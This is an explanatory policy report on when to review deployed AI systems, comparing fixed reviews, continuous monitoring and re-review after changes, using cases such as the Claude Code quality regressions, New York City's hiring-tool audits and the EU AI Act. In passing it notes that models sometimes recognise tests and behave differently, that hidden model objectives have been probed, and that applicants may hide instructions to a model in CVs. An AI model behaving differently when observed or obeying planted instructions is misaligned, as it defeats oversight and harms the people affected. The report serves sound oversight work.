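# When to Review Deployed AI Systems: Fixed Reviews, Continuous Monitoring and Re-Review After a Change

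## What can change in an AI system after it goes into use

Organisations that build, buy or regulate AI systems usually examine them before anyone relies on them. A hospital might test a diagnostic tool on old cases, or a company's lawyers and engineers might review a chatbot before customers use it. The findings apply to the system as it was when it was examined. Once it is in use, its supplier updates it, its users find new uses for it, and the conditions around it change. Whoever is responsible for the system has to decide when to review it again, and people who work on AI oversight disagree about the timing. Some would concentrate the effort at a few decision points, such as purchase, launch and retirement. Others would monitor the system continuously, or review it again after an important change.

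Much of the disagreement over when to review an AI system is about what can change and who would notice. The provider is the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A regulator enforces the law on both. An outside evaluator, such as an auditor or a university group, examines the system without having built or bought it.

### The model and the system around it

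In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between a model and a system is often ambiguous. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the structure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, treating a model as an essential component that becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added.

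Whether a failure comes from the model or from the components around it can determine who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had elicited the content.

Changes to the product around a model also affect how useful an earlier test of the model still is. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated changes to the product. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed the changes.

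### The layers that can change

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts changes by whether they affect the model, the rest of the system, its safeguards or the organisation around it. One of its hypothetical cases, used here as a running example, is a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

The weights change when someone retrains or replaces the model. The retailer's vendor might swap the general-purpose language model inside the tool for a newer one, or the HR department might retrain the tool on the latest twelve months of applications and, as a side effect, slightly shift its accuracy between demographic groups. Whoever makes the change knows about it, but a deployer that reaches the model over the internet may learn of a swap only if the provider announces it. Some services offer version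 pinning, which keeps the service on one named model version so that it does not change without notice.

Most products that use a language model have a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's input. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the assistant less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it reduced the quality of the assistant's code, and the company removed it four days later. Whoever writes the prompt, in this case the provider, can see such an edit, but customers usually see only the answers.

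Connecting a system to new tools and data sources expands what it can access. In CERRE's case, the retailer gives the hiring tool attendance records and performance reviews, which were not used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The deployer knows about these connections because it makes them, but the vendor may not.

Filters block certain inputs or outputs, and thresholds turn a score into a decision. The HR department might lower the shortlist cut-off and reweight the scoring through the vendor's settings screen. This changes who gets interviews, even though the code and training data stay the same. The deployer can look up the new settings, but an outside evaluator who tests the vendor's standard configuration will miss them.

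Serving infrastructure is the software and hardware that run the model, keep the history of a conversation and set how much computing each answer gets. Only the provider can see it directly, and everyone else sees only its effects. Two of the three Claude Code changes were made to this infrastructure. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the interface had seemed to freeze while the model worked through long problems. On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive.

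Human oversight can weaken even when the software stays the same. Suppose a recruiter used to read every application that the tool rejected and now, with more applications and the same hours, reads one in twenty. A wrong rejection is now much less likely to be noticed. Only the deployer can know that the recruiter's checks have changed, and the manager who signed the original approval may not be aware of it.

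A system's users and purposes can also change. The retailer may extend the tool from shop-floor jobs to every post it advertises, or use it to assess existing staff for promotion. Often this happens without a formal decision, as when a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant and people in HR start using it to compare candidates. A deployer can ask its staff which AI tools they use and for what, but the answers will be incomplete. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that employees with an authorised tool may still take some queries to AI services on personal accounts.

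The world around an AI system can change even if nobody modifies the system. Once many applicants write their CVs with a chatbot, a polished CV is less informative to an employer than it was when the vendor tested the hiring tool. This is usually called drift, a gradual shift in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can degrade performance. Nobody sees drift directly, so someone has to compare current results with a baseline, which is a record of the system's version, purpose and measured behaviour used to judge later changes. The deployer, here the employer, usually has the results because it knows whom it hired and how they turned out.

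A deployed AI system can be affected by changes to other AI systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that has linked tools from different vendors. One tool scores patients' risk before surgery, and another monitors their vital signs on the ward afterwards, with tighter alarm limits for patients scored as high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its tool on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. This changes which patients are scored as high-risk, so the ward tool may receive inputs outside the range on which its vendor validated it. Its alarms may then get worse even though nobody has altered it. The same problem can arise whenever one product uses a number produced by another.

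### Who can see what

The provider knows most about the weights, the prompt and the serving infrastructure, and the deployer knows most about settings, connections, staff and purpose. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found that both sides complained of missing information. Model developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and reports back. Organisations that rely on other companies' applications cannot see what those applications do with their data. Some of the obstacles to sharing information are legal, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent.

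Outside evaluators depend on the access they get. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A regulator sees mainly what companies file or report, plus what it has the power to demand. In 2026 the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act for the European Commission, gained an express power to order companies to give access to their systems and explain them. The power covers only systems the office itself supervises, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

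A change can be hard to recognise even for a developer with full access to the system. Anthropic had that access to Claude Code and began investigating user reports in early March, but it could not at first reproduce the problems through internal use or its test suites. Each of the three changes reached a different share of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. A language model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so one odd answer is weak evidence that anything has changed.

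### Four ways of timing oversight

A one-off review examines the system once, typically before purchase or launch. A calendar review repeats the examination at a fixed interval, say every January, whether or not anything has happened. Both are point-in-time reviews, meaning that each assesses the system on one occasion and the organisation relies on the result until the next review, if there is one.

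Under change-triggered re-review, someone must reassess the system when a specified event occurs or a measurement crosses a set threshold. For the hiring tool, the trigger might be the vendor's notice of a new model or a connection to a new source of staff data. The method needs a baseline and a rule for distinguishing routine maintenance from a material change, which is one large enough that the earlier conclusion no longer holds.

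Continuous monitoring collects evidence while the system runs. The retailer might track each week the share of each demographic group's applicants who reach the shortlist. This counts as continuous oversight only if somebody checks the figures and has the authority to act on them, for example by suspending the tool.

Fixed reviews, continuous monitoring and re-review each suit some of these changes better than others. When a vendor replaces a model, someone makes the change on a specific date, so a rule can require a re-review. Drift has no specific date, and neither does a recruiter's gradual shift from reading every rejection to reading a few. A calendar review may catch either, but up to a full interval late.

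Most regimes combine several methods, and the EU AI Act uses all four for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs independent assessment under EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I). Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before sale or first use. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. A "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that makes a high-risk system count as new, requires a new assessment. After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign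 competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These high-risk rules are not yet binding, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

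Under Article 44, a certificate issued by an independent assessor, called a notified body, lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, and any extension depends on a re-assessment. The retailer's vendor assesses itself, so it holds no such certificate and faces no expiry date. Most systems already on the market when the European Union's high-risk rules start to apply come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

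Hardly anyone in this field therefore argues for using only one method. People disagree about how much of a limited budget to spend on examining a system before launch and how much on monitoring it afterwards. They also disagree about whether the people monitoring a system should be able to stop it themselves or should first have to persuade whoever approved it. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions.

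## The case for reviewing at fixed decision points

People who favour fixed reviews accept that systems change after approval. They argue that a reviewer can get more done at a few scheduled decisions, such as whether to buy a system, release it or renew its contract, than at any other time.

### Why the moment of decision matters

Before the retailer in CERRE's example signs a contract for its hiring tool, it can ask the vendor for error rates by demographic group, insist on being told when the vendor replaces the model, or buy from a competitor. The vendor wants the sale, so it has a reason to agree. A year later, the retailer has connected the tool to its staff records and moved some of its recruiters to other work. A review at that stage may find the same fault an earlier one would have found, but dropping the tool now means rebuilding the old hiring process.

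Governments have a similar reason to act early. An official who stops a model after launch hurts the customers who rely on it as well as the company, whereas objecting before launch asks the company to forgo revenue it doesn't yet have. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the US Senate in September with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. The groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, publicly or internally, and for mandatory independent audits.

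An open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, cannot be undone. The developer could restrict or withdraw a model it served over the internet, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. People who run those copies on their own machines can remove the safeguards, and the developer has no logs of what they do. Researchers might still learn of misuse, but nobody could switch the model off. The release decision is therefore the last chance to withhold an open-weight model. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, and theft can happen without any decision to release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites experts who believed that determined state attackers could steal the weights of leading models. If they were right, a developer has reason to examine the risks before it trains a dangerous model.

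A dated decision also has an owner, the person who signs the purchase order or approves the launch. If the system later causes harm, investigators can ask that person what they knew. Responsibility for a monitoring dashboard is easier to spread across everyone who had access to it. US senators pressed this point in August 2026 when they asked the Trump administration which agencies and officials decide on the release, export and continued deployment of AI models, and under what legal authority (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

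Advocates also point to the shortage of people who can examine an advanced model well. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A fixed review lets a small team spend several weeks on one version, with the developer's engineers available to answer questions. The same team could not examine every model in use that closely every day.

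The shortage can also make a fixed review ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

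Fixed reviews appeal to companies because they make it clear when a company has complied. A firm that has submitted its model, waited the required number of days and received an answer can plan a launch. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider building a possible government access period into their release schedules. A duty to monitor continuously has no such end point, and a firm may discover that its monitoring was inadequate only after something has gone wrong.

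### Review before release in US policy

In 2026 the US government moved towards examining the most capable models before release, though Congress has not passed a law requiring it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

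Summaries of the order differ on when those 30 days fall. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* counts them back from public release, while Pillsbury counts them back from release to trusted partners. This matters if a company gives selected customers early access, because on Pillsbury's reading the government sees the model before they do.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licensing or permit requirement. The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that developers may find it hard to decline, since refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. According to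 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was refusing to release information about the framework as of early November 2026, so outsiders had little means of judging how it works in practice.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used US export controls, rather than the order, to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

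Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls after his department evaluated the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

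This episode complicates the argument from leverage. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 when the Commerce Department acted, and the department still got it withdrawn. A government can evidently keep considerable power over a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But every customer lost access for more than two weeks, including American customers whom the directive did not cover. If officials had raised the same concern before launch, nobody would have depended on the models yet. Officials could not have withdrawn an open-weight model after its release.

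Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed governing such decisions by law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines legislation to slow development, though he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under this legislation, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

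The government could block commercial release, training or internal use. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret. His plan also places evaluators inside companies, so it does not rely on fixed reviews alone.

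Amodei's plan moves the first decision point well before launch. A model that developers use to write their own code or run their own experiments can cause harm before its public release, so a review timed to that release would come too late. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period over time.

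Critics doubt that even the longer wait would slow AI development by much. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This result addresses Amodei's stated purpose for the wait, which is to slow development, but does not show how useful the time would be to a reviewer. The reviewer would have at least twice as long as the June order allows to examine a model before its developer started using it.

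Review periods tend to shrink. The administration considered a 90-day window before settling on 30, according to Mondaq, and Anthropic chose 14 days although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends at least 60. A company in a hurry has an obvious reason to shorten a review period, because it delays a product by a known number of days. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

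Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which a developer would need approval before release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent verification organisations would carry them out. The journalists think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

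Two competing proposals differ on what happens before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external use and would require models to meet government safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations, as Schiff's bill does, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

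None of these proposals is law. Amodei's is an outline without statutory text, and Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily. The MONITOR Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Almost no time is left, and if it lapses, Schiff would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto AI regulation. Federal review before release therefore still depends on a voluntary framework and on the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June.

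### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City requires a fixed review of hiring tools, and researchers and state auditors have examined how the requirement works. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses such a tool.

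The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and of different racial or ethnic groups. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

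Few employers appear to publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for them, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

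Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Auditing Work* after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. The law did not make clear which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers had settled these questions among themselves, and the researchers judged that their answers had failed to protect applicants.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach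 the department.

Most of this is a failure of scope and enforcement. An employer that decides a yearly audit requirement does not apply to its tool could decide the same about a weekly monitoring requirement, and a regulator that waits for complaints will miss breaches of either. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because they may not know that a tool played a part in their rejection.

The results weaken the claim that fixed reviews let firms know when they have complied. The audit date is clear, but it is unclear who must have an audit, and two public bodies that examined the same 32 companies reached very different counts. A fixed review gives certainty only if the law also specifies which systems it covers and what counts as passing.

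The yearly interval also has a weakness, because the law doesn't explicitly require a new audit when a vendor replaces the model during the year. An employer might therefore rely on an audit of a version it no longer uses. Nobody knows how often this happens in New York. Neither the researchers nor the Comptroller measured whether the tools' results changed between audits, so their findings can't show whether a year is too long.

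### Stale approvals and unrealistic tests

The obvious objection to fixed reviews is that their results go out of date. A reviewer who had approved the model behind Claude Code at its release would not have been prompted to look again when product changes made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026.

Defenders of fixed reviews can answer that an approval need not be permanent. New York's audits count for a year, and certificates under the EU AI Act will expire too. Leading developers also replace their models often, and someone can examine each new version when deciding whether to release it. These answers work reasonably well for changes to the model, but less well when someone lowers a shortlist cut-off or a recruiter stops doing checks, since neither change comes with a release.

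A better reply is to approve one recorded version for stated uses, so that the approval ends when either changes. The retailer could then keep the hiring tool's approval for shop-floor jobs but would need a new one before using it for promotions. This answers much of the objection, but somebody has to notice when the version or the use changes, so the organisation no longer relies on fixed dates alone.

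Another objection is that the conditions of a test differ from those of use, as happens with the hiring tool once applicants start using chatbots. AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which, Axios reports, leaves evaluators to work out how the models would act outside a test.

Testers have some advantages over people who monitor a live system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that testers may get a version of the model without its safety training, or may train it further to bring out dangerous abilities. Nobody could responsibly try this on a system that customers were using. Laboratory tests can therefore be harsher than ordinary use, and can reveal what a model might do if someone removed its safeguards.

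According to the same paper, however, it is "extremely likely" that evaluations will overlook important threats or fail to draw out everything a model can do. Models and testing methods have changed a great deal since the paper came out in December 2024, but testers can still look only for dangers they have thought of. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a passed test is that it is safe. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in testing, its developer has a strong reason to hold it back. If testers try for three weeks and get no such help, the model may be safe, or they may not have found the method that works.

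## The case for continuous oversight

People who favour continuous oversight start from the same weakness in testing. They argue that if a few weeks of examination will miss some faults, someone should keep looking for them while people use the system and have the power to restrict it when they find one.

### What shows up only in use

Some failures are too rare for a test to catch. If a team tries a customer-service chatbot on 10,000 test conversations and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 in 10,000, according to a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. A chatbot that handles a million conversations a day could still make almost 300 serious errors daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need three million test conversations without an error, which is as many conversations as ordinary use produces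 in three days.

Rao and colleagues point out that test conversations also leave out much of the variety in how people use a system. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

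*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* also describes feedback loops, in which a system influences the data that its owners later use to judge or retrain it. The retailer with the hiring tool sees the job performance only of people it hired, most of whom the tool had ranked highly. If the HR department retrains the tool on those records, the tool learns nothing about good applicants it rejected, and an early bias can grow. A reviewer can warn of this before launch but can't measure it, because the loop hasn't started. The paper is a position paper that gives examples without counting cases, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

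Other AI models also improve while a deployed one stays the same. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that comes to roughly a tenfold increase:

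growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The trend in time horizons compares successive new models, so a deployed model with fixed weights does not gain a longer time horizon. The trend still affects the threats a deployed system faces and what people expect of it. Someone attacking a bank's chatbot in December can use a far more capable model than the bank's testers had in January. A retailer that accepted a hiring tool's error rate because no other tool did better may find that rate hard to defend once a better tool is on sale.

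Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the bias that would arise if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

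On this trend, the best models at each yearly review would have a time horizon about ten times as long as that of the best models at the previous review. With quarterly reviews, it would be about 1.8 times as long. This is a good argument for short intervals between reviews, but a weaker one for monitoring live use, because a team could instead retest its frozen system every few months against attacks that use the newest models.

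### How continuous oversight works

The process begins with logging. For every application, the retailer's hiring tool records the input, the score, the model version, the settings and the recruiter's decision. Without the version and settings, nobody could tell whether a drop in quality followed an update. When a product combines several companies' services, each service may have its own log, and Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to piece such logs together.

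The team can't read every record, so it reviews samples. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the tool makes errors. A targeted sample, such as rejections just below the cut-off, finds errors faster but makes them look more common than they are.

Software can check every record. Simple checks calculate figures such as the share of each demographic group that reaches the shortlist or the number of applications that the tool failed to score. A second AI model can make harder judgements, such as whether the tool has summarised a CV accurately. This technique is known as LLM-as-a-judge. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would audit an AI auditor.

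An automated check also needs a standard. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. Both statements can be true of the same data, so more monitoring could not have settled whether COMPAS was fair until somebody chose which measure to apply.

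Human reviewers then examine a sample themselves. A recruiter might rank fifty applications without seeing the tool's scores, so that the team can check both the tool and the automated judge against the recruiter's ranking. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a large live system.

Reports from users and staff can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. One practitioner consulted by Rao and colleagues remarked that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some harms are also too diffuse for any one person to report. If the tool slightly lowers the chances of thousands of older applicants, none of them can detect the pattern from their own rejection.

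The team also repeats a fixed set of tests, for example by running the same 500 invented applications through the tool every week. Because the applications never change, a different result suggests that the system has changed, though the team needs statistics to tell a real change from chance variation. The tests will miss changes in the real applicants, which can be seen only in live data.

Continuous oversight needs an escalation rule that specifies in advance which findings go to whom, and how soon. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

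The last element is the power to act. Full retraining usually takes too long to fix an urgent fault in a live system, so the person in charge needs quicker options. They might send every rejection to a recruiter, limit the tool to shop-floor jobs, switch it off, or restore an earlier prompt, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. If the monitoring team has to persuade a product manager first, the tool may go on rejecting people in the meantime.

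### What practitioners report

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026, surveys the state of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that CAISI, part of NIST, held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. The report sorts the findings into six kinds of monitoring, and the table gives an example of each for the hiring tool.

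| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do highly ranked applicants still do well in the job? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Does the tool score every application on time? |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of what they get | How often do recruiters overrule the tool? |
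| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Do applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Do the published notices to applicants match how the retailer uses the tool? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Do many employers' copies of the tool reject the same people? |

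The workshops covered human factors more than the papers did, while security made up a larger share of the material from the papers. The team thought this might mean that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other in use.

The barriers that apply to every kind of monitoring fall into five groups, including a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility and the pace of change. Practitioners have no agreed standards to monitor against, and a measure that suits one use may not suit another. Companies also have no settled way to share incidents. Vendors add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them, which makes the first two problems worse.

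The fourth group is incentives. A customer may see no reason to pay extra for monitoring, and a company gains little by publicising its own failures. Internal procedures can also be an obstacle. One participant described waiting months for approval of a study with human subjects, even though the study was exempt from full ethical review. The last group is resources, meaning money, computing power and people who know what to look for.

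Other barriers affect only one kind of monitoring. To check functionality, a team needs to know the right answer, but in live use it often learns this late or never. The retailer finds out whether a new employee was a good choice only after some months, and it never finds out about the people it turned away. Security monitoring, like testing, is less reliable if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being observed, but monitoring everything a system does leaves fewer times when it is unobserved.

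The report only raises questions about how often to monitor. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether monitoring should follow a fixed schedule or respond to events. A paper in the review also raised the question of when re-evaluation can stop, for instance once a newer model has replaced the old one. Rao and colleagues do not answer these questions, and their definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement after deployment, so even a yearly survey would count.

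Each measurement of the hiring tool needs its own frequency, which depends on how quickly the evidence arrives and how much harm could occur between checks. The retailer can check every minute that the tool is running and every week how many women it shortlists, but it would learn nothing by checking daily whether people hired last month are performing well.

NIST AI 800-4 is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It does not test whether monitoring prevents harm, and many of those who told CAISI that monitoring was necessary do it for a living or study it. The team also stopped adding papers in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI agents.

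### Continuous oversight in law and government

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to base its post-market monitoring on a written plan included in the system's technical documentation. The provider must use monitoring data, which may come from deployers or other sources, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. In CERRE's hospital, the vendors would have to examine how the risk scores affect the ward alarms.

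The 2024 text also required the Commission to set a common template for these plans. In its original proposal for the European Union's Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, the Commission sought to replace the template with guidelines on monitoring. It wanted to give providers more flexibility, and estimated that the whole package could save between €297 million and €433 million. Flexibility has some merit, since a hiring tool and a ward alarm need different measurements. But if every provider designs its own plan, a regulator will find it harder to compare providers or notice what one has left out.

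Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. In the 2024 text, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count as such a breach. The provider must report most incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the duty's purposes.

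Neither article will have much practical effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Authorities learn of harm from incident reports after it has happened, but a tool's accuracy may decline slowly without ever causing an event that anyone would report. Monitoring under Article 72 is supposed to catch that kind of decline.

US federal cybersecurity has an older version of continuous oversight. Before a federal agency runs an information system, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate, which accepts the security risk. Agencies traditionally renewed these authorisations about every three years. NIST's guidance now also describes ongoing authorisation, in which the agency monitors the system's security controls after the usual initial authorisation, checking each control at a suitable frequency. The official reviews the results at agreed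 intervals, or sooner after an event such as a breach, and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable.

This arrangement keeps the named decision-maker whom supporters of fixed reviews value and gives that person fresh evidence. It is harder to apply to AI, because software can give a clear yes or no on whether a server has the latest security patch but not on whether a hiring tool ranks people fairly.

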